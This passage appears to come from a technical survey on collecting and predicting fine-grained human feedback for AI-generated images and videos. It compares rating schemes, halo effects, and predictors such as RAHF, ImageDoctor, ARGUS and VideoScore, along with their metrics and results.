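For images, Xu and colleagues use VQAScore, an existing model that estimates how likely it is that an image shows a given text, to answer the question with the largest weight. That question therefore doesn't use VisionReward's own annotations.

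The checklist predicts overall preference about as well as a single-score model. On the HPSv2 test set, VisionReward scored 81.7%, behind HPSv2 and MPS but ahead of PickScore at 79.8%. On Xu and colleagues' own 500 image pairs, excluding ties, VisionReward scored 59.5%, PickScore 57.6% and MPS only 50.7%. A test of this size has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the lead over PickScore may be chance. The low score for MPS is less likely to be chance, and suggests that its accuracy depends heavily on the kind of images it judges.

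The video version has 64 questions, including some about motion and stability. On six-second clips, it predicted 72.1% of choices, while the next-best model predicted 62.5%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to movement, which image models miss because they judge single frames. But the test clips came from the same three generators as VisionReward's generated training clips, which probably helped too. On another test with clips of up to two seconds, PickScore did slightly better, with 75.4% to VisionReward's 74.4%.

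### Whether raters keep the aspects apart

The halo effect is the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated virtues. In image rating, it would lead a rater who likes a picture to raise all its scores, including the score for matching the prompt. Four aspect scores would then contain little more information than one.

The MPS results show that raters did not merely record their general liking twice. If they had, each model would have predicted both aspects about equally well. CLIP, which measures the match between image and text, predicted 82.7% of the alignment choices but only 68.1% of the aesthetic ones. The LAION predictor, which rates beauty from the image alone, predicted 69.4% of the alignment choices and 82.9% of the aesthetic ones. Its alignment result is still well above the roughly 50% expected of a model that doesn't use the prompt, which suggests that prettier images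 also tend to be more faithful, that beauty sways the raters, or both.

Correlations between the ratings can't easily separate these two explanations. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare image pairs on six aspects and overall. The overall rating correlated strongly with every aspect except object adherence (whether the requested objects are present). Ratings of object adherence and correct composition were also correlated. But one person gave all seven ratings for a pair, so a halo effect would produce such correlations even between unrelated qualities.

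When Parthasarathy and colleagues put the same questions to the language model GPT-4o, its ratings of separate aspects barely correlated with one another. This may be because GPT-4o judged the images poorly, since random errors weaken any correlation. Its agreement with people was low on every aspect, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.11 and 0.23, where 0 is chance level. The weak correlations could also mean that the qualities are independent and the human raters blurred them together.

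Object adherence mattered little to Parthasarathy's raters, whereas matching the prompt has by far the largest weight in VisionReward. The two findings cover different things, because VisionReward's question covers the whole prompt, including composition, which did matter to Parthasarathy's raters. Also, if most of the images they compared contained the requested objects, object adherence would rarely have decided a comparison.

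ImageReward's data may also show a halo effect. Prompts with a larger share of phrases such as "8k" or "highly detailed" received higher average ratings for fidelity, overall quality and alignment. Annotators may have rated sharper images higher on alignment because they looked better. But a prompt made up largely of such phrases also describes less content, so the generator has less to get wrong.

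The best evidence for a halo effect comes from an experiment with faces. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four portraits. They described the portraits as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference", and all later rated how attractive each face was. The researchers analyzed only the real photographs, since these could not contain a generator's mistakes.

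Participants tended to rank the more attractive photograph higher even when the instruction was to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018). The effect was significantly larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). Careful wording therefore reduces the halo effect but does not remove it. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking, so some of the association may come from them adjusting their ratings to be consistent. The photographs may also have differed in sharpness or lighting.

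Reward models seem to pick up the same bias. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits, changing one attribute at a time, and correlated the strength of each edit with the models' scores. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of the 40 attributes for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and MPS (0.49), even though MPS was trained on separate aspects. For ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30, and three other attributes had stronger correlations. Mannering and colleagues suggest this may be because ImageReward's instructions put less emphasis on personal taste.

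Common quality checks would miss such a bias. *D-Judge* (2024) collected separate scores for quality, alignment and aesthetic appeal, showed raters some images twice, and excluded those whose scores changed. A rater who always gives pretty pictures extra points for alignment would pass this check. Having different people rate different aspects would be a better safeguard, because one person's liking for an image could no longer influence its scores on several aspects, although the image's beauty could still sway each rater.

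### What an overall score adds

An overall score is useful alongside aspect scores because the aspects may not cover everything and people may weigh them differently. It shows how people trade one quality against another. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues told annotators how to make these trade-offs. Fidelity and harmlessness usually come before alignment with the prompt, but an image that matches the prompt clearly better may rank higher if its other faults are slight and it shows no body errors. The overall rankings therefore partly reflect the researchers' priorities. VisionReward instead estimates the trade-offs from people's choices.

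An overall score can also reflect reactions that no aspect covers. Zhang and colleagues told annotators to include their subjective preferences in the overall score, which may be why MPS predicts only 74% of overall choices but about 84% of the choices on each aspect. A weighted sum like VisionReward's also always lets merits offset faults, so good lighting can partly make up for a third arm, whereas a person giving an overall rating can decide that the arm ruins the picture.

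The overall score is therefore most useful as a check on the aspects. If two images have similar aspect scores but people clearly prefer one of them, either the list of aspects is incomplete or the raters have misjudged an aspect.

### Newer datasets

Recent datasets are more specialized. *TASTE* (2026) has designers judge AI-generated graphic design on several dimensions. Designers suit this task because untrained raters may notice that a poster looks wrong but not know whether the problem is the layout or the lettering.

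*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) uses a single preference score instead of separate aspect ratings, and links each score to a particular user. Its dataset has 70,000 ratings of 5,000 images from FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, an average of 14 per image. Averaging the scores across users would erase the differences in taste that the dataset is meant to capture. Linking scores to users makes sense for aesthetics, but whether an image contains an error such as a sixth finger doesn't depend on the viewer's taste.

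A few raters may be enough for questions on which raters are meant to agree. In *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, 12 people answered four questions about each of 30 images. The reliability of the scores, roughly the share of their variation that comes from the images rather than the raters, was 0.78 for a single rater and 0.98 for the average of all 12. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, three raters would reach about 0.92. The test is small and its questions are narrow, so broader questions about beauty would probably need more raters.

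## Training a model to predict the annotations

Feedback predictors differ mainly in how they represent a flaw's location. Rich Automatic Human Feedback (RAHF), the model that Liang and colleagues trained on RichHF-18K, outputs heatmaps. *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same data to train a vision-language model that proposes boxes around possible flaws, describes them in text, and then outputs scores and heatmaps. ARGUS, which Li and colleagues trained on Achilles-600K, outputs boxes and defect categories.

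| | RAHF (2023) | ImageDoctor (2025) | ARGUS (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | ViT and T5 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Training data | RichHF-18K | RichHF-18K | Achilles-600K |
| Aspect scores | Four | Four | None |
| Regions | Two heatmaps | Boxes and two heatmaps | Boxes |
| Text output | Prompt with misaligned words marked | Written reasoning | Defect categories and written reasoning |

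### How RAHF combines image and prompt

RAHF starts from two standard networks, ViT for encoding images and T5 for encoding and writing text. ViT divides the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector called a token. The words of the prompt also become tokens. RAHF joins all the tokens into one sequence and applies self-attention, which updates each token using information from the others. For example, the token for a patch of yellow petals can be updated with information from the word "red" in the prompt, and vice versa.

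RAHF produces each kind of annotation differently:

- **Heatmaps.** RAHF puts the image tokens back into their grid. Further layers double the grid's height and width four times, which undoes the 16-fold reduction from pixels to patches. Every value in the result lies between 0 and 1.
- **Scores.** Similar layers reduce the same grid to a single number between 0 and 1.
- **Misaligned keywords.** T5 writes out the prompt again and adds the suffix "_0" to each misaligned word. If the prompt asks for a yellow cat and the image shows a black one, the correct output is "a yellow_0 cat".

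Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses. The heatmaps and scores each have a squared-error loss, and the rewritten prompt has a cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the correct next word a high probability.

Liang and colleagues built two versions of the model. The first has seven output heads, or final groups of layers, which all work from the same internal features: two for heatmaps, four for scores and one for keywords. The second, the augmented-prompt version, has only three heads, one for each kind of output, and puts the name of the task, such as "implausibility heatmap", in front of the prompt. The task name passes through self-attention with the rest of the input, so the image features can change with the task. This version needs seven passes through the network to produce a full set of annotations, while the first needs only one.

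### Measuring the predictions

For scores, researchers report Pearson's linear correlation, which measures how closely predicted and human scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely their orderings of the images match. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when there is no relationship. If people score four images 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a model predicts 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.95, the rank correlation is 1 because the order is right, but the linear correlation is 0.89 because the spacing is off. Neither correlation drops if a model's scores are all too high by the same amount, which matters when keeping only the images above a fixed score.

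For keyword predictions, precision is the share of the words marked by the model that are also marked in the human labels. Recall is the share of the human-marked words that the model also marks. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. For the RichHF-18K prompt "Two cats watering roses in a greenhouse", the human labels mark "two", "watering" and "greenhouse", and RAHF marks "two" and "greenhouse", so precision is 100%, recall is 67% and F1 is 80%.

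Heatmaps have more measures, most of them from research on where people look in pictures:

| Measure | What it compares | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | The squared difference at each pixel, averaged | 0 |
| Correlation coefficient (CC) | Pearson's correlation between the pixel values of the two maps | 1 |
| Similarity (SIM) | The overlap of the maps after scaling each to a total of 1 | 1 |
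| Kullback-Leibler divergence (KLD) | The same scaled maps, with a heavy penalty where the prediction is near zero but people marked a flaw | 0 |
| Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) | The predicted value at marked places, in standard deviations above the map's average | No upper limit |
| AUC-Judd | How often a marked place has a higher predicted value than an unmarked one | 1 (0.5 for guessing) |

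When people marked nothing on an image, only the squared error can be calculated. An empty map has no variation to correlate with, can't be scaled to sum to 1, and has no marked places at which to check the prediction. Liang and colleagues therefore calculated the other measures only on images with marks, which were 926 of the 995 test images for artifacts and 851 for misalignments.

### Why squared error flatters a heatmap

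Most of an image is unmarked, so a predicted heatmap can miss every flaw and still have a small mean squared error. In a square image, one RichHF-18K disc covers π × (1/20)² = 0.785% of the area. If all three annotators click on the same spot and nowhere else, the true map is 1 inside the disc and 0 elsewhere. An empty prediction is then wrong by 1 on 0.785% of the pixels and right on the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.00785. If only one annotator clicks there, the true value inside the disc is 1/3 and the error of the empty prediction falls to 0.00087. For comparison, RAHF's errors on the test set are 0.00920 for artifacts and 0.00304 for misalignments.

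As a training loss, squared error also favors faint maps. Imagine that a network has narrowed a unanimous disc down to five equally likely places. It could output one of three maps:

| Predicted map | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.00785 |
| One of the five places at full strength | 0.01256 |
| All five places at strength 0.2 | 0.00628 |

If a flaw is equally likely to be in any of five places, a network that marks one of them at full strength is wrong four times out of five. Each wrong guess is penalized twice, once for the missed flaw and once for the false one, so the network does best by predicting a low value at all five. *HEIE* (Yang, Zhen and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with its heatmap predictor. Training with squared error often produced maps whose values were too low, so Yang and colleagues switched to focal loss, which gives less weight to the many easy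 pixels.

The correlation coefficient (CC) is more informative because it depends only on a map's pattern, not on how faint the map is overall. The map with five faint places has a CC of 0.44. The CC would be 0.57 with three candidate places and 0.23 with seventeen. Real heatmaps are messier, but these examples help to interpret the published figures.

### What RAHF predicts well

These are the linear correlations with human scores on the RichHF-18K test set:

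| Model | Plausibility | Aesthetics | Faithfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, not retrained | 0.010 | 0.131 | 0.346 | 0.202 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 0.390 | 0.357 | 0.398 | 0.353 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 0.495 | 0.370 | 0.108 | 0.337 |
| RAHF, seven heads | 0.666 | 0.605 | 0.487 | 0.582 |
| RAHF, augmented prompt | 0.693 | 0.600 | 0.474 | 0.580 |

PickScore's correlation with plausibility can't be distinguished from zero, since chance typically produces correlations of about 0.03 in a test of this size. The network is probably not the cause of the low correlation, because CLIP, on which PickScore is based, reached 0.390 after fine-tuning on plausibility scores.

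ResNet-50, an older network that processes only the image, did fairly well on plausibility and badly on faithfulness. Without the prompt, a model can still detect a deformed hand but can't tell whether a color is the one requested.

The two versions of RAHF score similarly and differ mainly on artifact heatmaps. The augmented-prompt version has a CC of 0.556 there, while the seven-head version has 0.425, which is below ResNet-50's 0.506. Liang and colleagues suggest that a single set of features could not serve seven tasks equally well. Both versions do poorly on misalignment heatmaps, with a CC of 0.212 for the augmented prompt and 0.206 for seven heads.

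RAHF is also weak at identifying misaligned keywords. The augmented-prompt version has a precision of 61.3%, a recall of 34.1% and an F1 of 43.9%. For every 100 misaligned words, it finds about 34 and wrongly marks about 22 others. RAHF does better in the two published examples, finding two of three misaligned words in one and three of four in the other. Some of the errors may come from labels that can't be checked against the image, such as "Leica". Also, most words in a prompt match the image, so copying a word without the suffix is usually correct, and the model may have learned to mark a word only when the mismatch is obvious.

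*Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) describes a method that, without training on marked prompts, finds the prompt words that don't match the image. It estimates how much each word raises or lowers CLIP's image-text match score, and marks the words whose contribution falls below a negative threshold.

### How ImageDoctor reasons before it scores

ImageDoctor replaces RAHF's purpose-built network with a general vision-language model already trained on a wide range of images and text. The model follows a procedure that Guo and colleagues call "look-think-predict". It first writes the coordinates of boxes around possible flaws, then a short assessment of each aspect, and finally the four scores as ordinary text.

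A language model can't write a heatmap as text, so ImageDoctor adds a small network, the heatmap decoder, to produce it. The language model outputs a special token for the kind of heatmap needed, artifact or misalignment. That token carries information from the image, the prompt and the reasoning written so far. The decoder combines the token with the image features through attention in both directions, then enlarges the result to the size of the image.

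Supervised training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to output scores directly. In the second, it learns the full procedure from written examples, which Guo and colleagues had to create because RichHF-18K contains no explanations. They derived the boxes from the human heatmaps. For the reasoning, they gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash the image, the human scores and keywords, and copies of the image with the flawed regions circled. They asked it to explain the scores as if it were the original evaluator, without mentioning the circled copies. The explanations therefore give possible reasons for the scores, which may differ from the annotators' own.

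The model then goes through 400 steps of reinforcement learning with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each image, it writes several responses, and each response receives a reward. The advantage of a response is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. GRPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The reward is the sum of three parts:

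- **The grounding reward** is for the boxes. Together they should cover the marked areas, each should contain little unmarked area, and they should not overlap much. If people marked nothing, the model gets the full reward of 1 for proposing no boxes and 0 for proposing any. It also gets 0 for proposing none when there are marks.
- **The score reward** adds up 1 − |human score − predicted score| over the four aspects. A prediction of 0.70 where people gave 0.83 earns 0.87.
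- **The heatmap reward** adds up 1 − the squared distance between the predicted and human maps, for artifacts and misalignments.

The heatmap reward has the weakness described above. If the distance is an average over pixels, an empty map that misses a unanimous disc gets a reward of 0.992 out of 1. A slightly better score could easily outweigh the difference in reward between a useful map and an empty one.

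### Large gains in scores, small gains in heatmaps

Guo and colleagues compared ImageDoctor with RAHF's published results and also retested the released version of RAHF. The table gives linear correlations for the scores and the CC for the heatmap.

| | RAHF, published | RAHF, retested | ImageDoctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility score | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.727 |
| Aesthetics score | 0.600 | 0.636 | 0.681 |
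| Faithfulness score | 0.474 | 0.563 | 0.808 |
| Overall score | 0.580 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| Average of the four scores | 0.586 | 0.638 | 0.741 |
| Misalignment heatmap | 0.212 | 0.219 | 0.225 |

In Guo and colleagues' main results, the average score correlation rose from 0.586 to 0.741. The gain is about a third smaller against the retested baseline, which is a fairer comparison because the same team tested both models. With either baseline, faithfulness accounts for more than half of the improvement. The misalignment heatmap, which should show where the faithfulness errors are, barely changed.

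RAHF's published NSS for artifact maps is 3.085, far above ImageDoctor's 1.884, but RAHF reached only 1.808 in the retest. The two teams probably calculated NSS differently, so the published values can't be compared directly.

Guo and colleagues measured performance after each stage of training:

| Stage | Average score correlation | Artifact heatmap CC | Misalignment heatmap CC |
|---|---|---|---|
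| Scores only | 0.660 | None | None |
| Scores and heatmaps without boxes or reasoning | 0.655 | 0.532 | 0.165 |
| Supervised training on the full procedure | 0.720 | 0.558 | 0.224 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 0.741 | 0.571 | 0.225 |

Even before it was trained to reason, the vision-language model scored images better than the retested RAHF. Training on boxes and reasoning then produced the largest further gain. Leaving out the boxes hurt the misalignment heatmap most, lowering its CC from 0.224 to 0.160. Leaving out the written reasoning hurt the scores more, lowering the average correlation from 0.720 to 0.708. Reinforcement learning improved the scores but left the misalignment heatmap almost unchanged, as one would expect if the heatmap reward is nearly the same for good maps and empty ones. Without the grounding reward, the artifact CC was 0.566 instead of 0.571, so that reward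 seems to contribute little.

Most of the benefit of reasoning comes from training on it, not from writing it out for each new image. When Guo and colleagues replaced the trained model's reasoning with a fixed template, the average score correlation was still 0.729. A developer scoring millions of images can therefore skip the reasoning and lose little accuracy.

Without further training, ImageDoctor also predicted human ratings better than earlier preference models on two other datasets, GenAI-Bench and TIFA. This is reassuring because RichHF-18K contains mostly images from old Stable Diffusion models. Newer training data is also available. For example, *AGIDefect-4K* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that covers 15 generators and includes masks and written explanations of defects.

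### Progress on artifact heatmaps

HEIE had already reached an artifact CC of 0.574 on RichHF-18K, slightly above ImageDoctor's 0.571, but Guo and colleagues' tables omit it. ImageDoctor has a better KLD, at 1.477 compared with HEIE's 1.634, so neither model is clearly ahead.

HEIE is also built on a vision-language model, but it produces two artifact heatmaps. One comes from a small version of the whole image and suits large errors such as a third leg. The other comes from enlarged sections and suits small errors such as a twisted finger. HEIE estimates how uncertain each map is and gives the more certain one more weight when combining them. The whole-image map alone had a CC of 0.502, and the map from enlarged sections had 0.504. Combining them with fixed weights raised the CC only to 0.511, while weighting by uncertainty raised it to 0.574.

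Yang and colleagues also tested whether better localization would improve the plausibility score. HEIE calculates that score partly from its own heatmap, and the score's correlation with the human scores is 0.697. Substituting the human heatmap raised the correlation to 0.743. Knowing where people saw flaws therefore helps to predict how severely they judged the image, although the comparison is biased toward the human map because the same annotators gave the scores.

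HEIE's results also seem to conflict with ImageDoctor's. HEIE reports a correlation of only 0.216 when its model writes the plausibility score as text, and concludes that language models handle numbers badly. ImageDoctor also writes its scores as text but reaches 0.727 on the same aspect. The difference probably comes from training, since ImageDoctor's training devotes a whole stage to written scores and later rewards the model for getting them right.

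Predictors lose accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on. HEIE's CC on AbHuman, a dataset of flawed human figures, was 0.684 after training on AbHuman and 0.506 after training on RichHF-18K. On RichHF-18K, its CC was 0.574 after training on RichHF-18K and 0.433 after training on AbHuman. Different images and different marking rules could both cause such a drop, and the test can't separate their effects.

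### How ARGUS matches boxes

Li and colleagues wanted a predictor that identifies each defect separately, with a category and a tight box. They started with supervised training on 10,000 examples with written explanations. As with ImageDoctor, a Gemini model wrote the explanations after receiving the verified human annotations. They withheld the image's prompt, so the explanations had to rely on what is visible. Supervised training matters here because reinforcement learning can only strengthen good responses that the model already produces sometimes, and an untrained model rarely writes accurate coordinates for small defects.

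Li and colleagues then train ARGUS with reinforcement learning, again using GRPO, and reward it for boxes and categories that match the human annotations. Comparing boxes is harder than comparing scores, because an image can have several defects and their order has no meaning. If the human boxes are around a hand and then a foot, and ARGUS lists the foot first, comparing them in order would count two errors where there are none. The reward therefore uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing of predicted and human boxes with the highest total overlap.

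They measure this overlap by generalized intersection over union (GIoU):

GIoU = IoU − (area of the enclosing box − combined area of the two boxes) / (area of the enclosing box)

The enclosing box is the smallest rectangle that contains both boxes. Plain IoU is 0 for any two boxes that do not overlap, so it gives the same reward however far apart they are. GIoU does depend on the distance. If two 40 × 40 squares sit side by side with a gap of 20 pixels, the enclosing box has an area of 4,000 and the squares together cover 3,200, so the GIoU is −0.2. With a gap of 220 pixels, it falls to −0.73. The model therefore gets a higher reward for moving a box closer to the defect, even before the boxes overlap.

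### The gate on category rewards

A model could earn rewards for categories without finding any defects. Bad hands are so common that "human anatomy" is often a safe guess. Li and colleagues prevent this with a gate:

reward = format + location + gate × (category rewards at three levels of detail)

The gate is 1 if the matched boxes have a mean IoU of at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. For a box of the median size in their test, about 35 × 35 pixels, a sideways error of 12 pixels is enough to set the gate to 0. If ARGUS correctly reports a deformed hand but draws the box around the elbow, it receives no reward for the category. The matching pairs only as many boxes as the shorter list contains, and the published formula has no separate term for unmatched boxes, so a response with one accurate box can pass even if the image has three defects.

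The researchers also balanced the training batches so that hands would not dominate, and added images showing correct hands and limbs. Otherwise, ARGUS might have learned to flag every hand.

The table shows the effect of removing each part. Detection F1 measures how well ARGUS labels images as defective or normal, and box overlap is the mean IoU with the human boxes.

| Version of ARGUS | Detection F1 | Box overlap |
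|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.832 | 0.754 |
| Without the gate | 0.789 | 0.425 |
| Without explanations based on verified boxes | 0.751 | 0.615 |
| Without matching | 0.685 | 0.521 |
| Without balanced batches | 0.742 | 0.711 |

Without the gate, box overlap fell by almost half while detection F1 stayed at 0.789. Judged on detection alone, that version would look nearly as good, but its boxes would be a poor basis for repairing an image. Matching has the largest effect on detection, probably because training without it penalizes correct answers that come in a different order.

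### How far to trust the comparison with general models

ARGUS's box overlap of 0.754 is close to the 0.79 between Achilles-600K's own annotators. When Li and colleagues asked general-purpose models for boxes, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.281 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.236. ARGUS had the advantage of training on data with the same categories and box style, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that prompting a general model for coordinates cannot replace training on localized defects.

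The detection results are less convincing. The test has 1,185 defective images and only 198 normal ones, so a program that always answered "defective" would have an F1 of 0.92, higher than ARGUS's. Some of the results for other models are also impossible on this test. Gemini's stated recall of 82% means it correctly flagged about 973 defective images, and its stated precision of 56% means it flagged about 1,745 images in total, but the test contains only 1,383. The precision and recall for MagicAssessor, Wang and colleagues' earlier detector, match the figures published for that detector's own test set. Li and colleagues may have combined results from different sets of images. The ablations are more reliable because they compare versions of one model, but independent tests are needed to confirm how far ARGUS is ahead of other models.

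*SalArt-VQA* (2026) provides separate evidence that general models detect defects better than they locate them. Models answer four questions about each flawed image: whether there is an artifact, which part of the scene it affects, which box contains it and which description fits. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 99.4% of the artifacts but answered all four questions correctly for only 53.3% of the images. It and the open model Gemma-4-31B were both better at detecting and describing artifacts than at locating them. Claude Opus 4.6, however, did best at naming the affected part.

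Detecting whether an image is flawed may not need a large dataset. *ArtifactLens* (2026) uses hundreds of labels rather than hundreds of thousands. It shows a vision-language model labeled examples and optimizes the model's instructions, with separate checks for parts such as the face and arms. This suits a developer who only wants to discard flawed images, but region-level training also requires the location of each flaw.

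### Why faithfulness is easier to score than to locate

ImageDoctor's correlation with human faithfulness scores is 0.808, its highest for any aspect, but its misalignment heatmap has a CC of 0.225, less than half that of its artifact heatmap. In the earlier example, a map with three equally likely places for one disc has a CC of 0.57, and a map with seventeen has a CC of 0.23. Those seventeen places would cover more than an eighth of the image.

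Part of the gap comes from how the images were labeled. RichHF-18K's annotators marked wrong counts only in the prompt, so if an image shows two cats instead of three, the ground-truth misalignment heatmap is empty. A model that finds the error and highlights the two cats predicts the score more accurately but the heatmap less accurately. To match the annotators' heatmap, it would have to learn their labeling rules as well as recognize what the image shows.

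Even when an error is confined to part of an image, there is often no single correct place to mark it. If a sofa is blue when the prompt asked for green, the whole sofa is wrong, and three annotators may click on three different cushions. They can give the same faithfulness score even though their discs do not overlap. Averaging removes much of the disagreement from a score, but averaging these maps produces a heatmap with three faint discs. Each annotator's own map would have a CC of only 0.57 with that average. Artifacts have this problem too, but annotators have less choice about where to click on a sixth finger. Guo and colleagues likewise attribute ImageDoctor's weaker results to disagreement about which regions count as misaligned.

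Pretraining also prepares a vision-language model better for scoring faithfulness than for predicting a map. The model learns from huge numbers of captioned images whether a text fits a picture, which is almost the same task as scoring, but captions seldom record which pixels correspond to which words.

If noisy human clicks are the main limit, training a larger network on the same heatmaps will not help much. *Mismatch Quest* (Gordon, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) avoids the clicks by creating the errors artificially. Language models write plausible but wrong captions for existing images, along with explanations, and visual grounding models, which find the region that a phrase describes, mark the mismatch. Vision-language models fine-tuned on this data learned to explain mismatches and indicate them in the image. The locations are marked consistently across examples, but a language model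 invented the errors, and a generator's real mistakes may be different.

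## Collecting and predicting feedback on video

Predictors such as RAHF and ImageDoctor process one image at a time, so they cannot detect a jerky walk or a coat that changes color halfway through a clip. Feedback on video therefore needs to cover additional aspects and record when a flaw occurs as well as where.

### What time adds

Motion quality is how smoothly and believably things move. Temporal consistency is whether people, objects and backgrounds keep their identity from frame to frame. In video, physical plausibility applies to events as well as shapes, so a glass that fills before anyone pours is an error. In their survey of video post-training, Li and colleagues add that small errors build up over time. Over a long clip, a face can gradually become someone else's even though no two neighboring frames differ much.

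These qualities can conflict. *VideoScore* (He, Jiang et al., 2024) compared simple automatic measures with human ratings of generated clips. The structural similarity of adjacent frames had a rank correlation of 0.31 with ratings of temporal consistency, but −0.31 with ratings of how much the clip moves. A still image is perfectly consistent, so a generator rewarded only for consistency could learn to produce clips with almost no motion.

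Some flaws last only a few frames. If a hand has six fingers for three frames of a 24-frame-per-second clip, a model that takes two frames per second samples only every twelfth frame and has a 25% chance of catching the error. *Thinking with Frames* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives low sampling rates as one reason why video reward models miss deformed bodies. Other flaws, such as a flash or a sudden disappearance, are invisible in any single frame because only the change between frames is wrong.

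### Ratings on five aspects

For their dataset VideoFeedback, He and colleagues hired 20 raters, mostly graduate students, to score 33,600 clips from 11 generators. The clips last one to three seconds. Raters gave each clip a 1 (bad), 2 (average) or 3 (good) on each of five aspects. They later reviewed the clips with a 3 on every aspect and raised some scores to 4 (perfect). He and colleagues also added 4,000 clips of real footage and gave them a 4 on every aspect without asking the raters, which brings the total to 37,600.

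Each VideoFeedback rater scored between 1,000 and 2,000 clips, so most clips must have had only one rater. RichHF-18K averages three people's scores, but in VideoFeedback a careless or unusually strict score usually enters the training data without being averaged with others. The researchers did check samples of the ratings and corrected several raters who were too lenient.

They also converted all clips to 8 frames per second so that differences in frame rate would not affect the ratings. They did this by dropping frames from some generators' clips and interpolating new ones for others, which can alter the flaws that the raters were looking for. Dropping frames can delete a brief flaw, and interpolation can smooth over a jump.

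The table shows how well raters agreed in a trial on 100 clips before the main annotation. The last two columns give the rank correlation between each of two models' scores and the human ratings on the test set.

| Aspect | What raters judged | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | VideoScore | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | Clarity, resolution, brightness, color | 0.09 | 0.847 | 0.136 |
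| Temporal consistency | Whether objects and people stay the same | 0.56 | 0.815 | 0.176 |
| Dynamic degree | How much changes | 0.57 | 0.684 | 0.282 |
| Text-to-video alignment | Match with the prompt | 0.13 | 0.595 | 0.257 |
| Factual consistency | Match with common sense and facts | −0.09 | 0.846 | 0.302 |

The raters' agreement on visual quality and factual consistency was no better, or barely better, than chance, though not necessarily because they were careless. On visual quality, 79% of their ratings matched. If nearly all the clips in the trial deserved the same score, chance alone would produce about 77% agreement, and the trial could hardly show whether the raters agreed on difficult cases. An earlier trial on 30 clips gave kappas between 0.27 and 0.49. Neither trial strongly supports relying on labels that mostly come from one person.

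VideoScore, the predictor trained on these ratings, is a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that accepts up to 128 frames. It has two versions. One outputs its five scores as text and can give only whole numbers. The other, whose results are in the table, replaces the layer that produces words with a linear layer that outputs five decimal numbers. On VideoFeedback's own test set, the text version has a slightly higher average correlation (0.771 versus 0.757). On GenAI-Bench, where the task is to pick the clip that users preferred, the linear version is right 78.5% of the time and the text version 59.0%. The text version probably produces many ties, because averaging five whole numbers from 1 to 4 gives only 16 possible results.

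VideoScore's scores correlate surprisingly well with human ratings of visual quality, given that raters barely agreed on this aspect. The test set makes these ratings easier to predict than that disagreement suggests. Of its 760 clips, 80 are real footage that was automatically scored 4, so a model can gain accuracy by recognizing real video. The generators also range from early models with 256 × 256 output to Sora, so recognizing a weak generator helps considerably in predicting a low score.

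On EvalCrafter, a separate benchmark with three raters per clip, VideoScore's correlation with human ratings fell to 0.424 for visual quality. For temporal consistency it was 0.513, slightly below the 0.535 achieved by comparing adjacent frames with CLIP. Only its text alignment correlation (0.595) stayed at the same level and beat all the alternatives. He et al. also used VideoScore to select one of five clips for each EvalCrafter prompt, and the benchmark's automatic scores rose for seven of the eight generators tested.

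### Choices, ties and changing criteria

VideoReward, from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), is trained on people's choices between clips on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. Visual quality covers properties such as resolution and color. Motion quality includes physical plausibility, which VideoFeedback's raters judged under factual consistency.

People often find two short clips equally good, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula gives no separate probability to a tie. VideoReward's training loss adds a constant θ that makes room for one:

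P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + θ · e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With θ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. VideoReward uses θ = 5, so two clips with the same score each have a 1/6 chance of winning and a 2/3 chance of tying. If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, the probabilities are 0.35 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.58 for a tie. A clear preference therefore becomes the most likely outcome only when the predicted scores differ substantially.

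VideoScore2 (2025), the successor to VideoScore, outputs its reasoning before its scores. MJ-Video, another predictor trained on fine-grained preferences, is closer to the original VideoScore. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (Wang, Xie and Nakayama, 2026) describes MJ-Video as producing scores on several criteria in a single pass through the network.

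A fixed list of aspects suits some clips better than others. For example, a wrestling match gives a rater much more physics to judge than a conversation at a table. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnifiedReward-Flex, a model for images and video that starts from three standard aspects and adds others when they are relevant. For a clip full of physical contact, it added one for action dynamics and physics. However, aspect scores from two clips are harder to compare if the aspects differ. VisionReward avoids this problem by using the same 64 questions for every video, but many of them will be irrelevant to any given clip.

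### Locating flaws in frames

REACT, the model introduced in *Thinking with Frames*, looks for structural distortions in individual frames. Wang and colleagues chose frames because most such distortions are visible in one frame, and because annotating frames takes far less work than annotating whole videos. They distinguish eight types of distortion:

- deformed limbs, extra limbs and missing limbs
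- deformed torsos and deformed faces
- distorted or collapsed objects
- motion blur
- mesh penetration, in which one solid object passes through another

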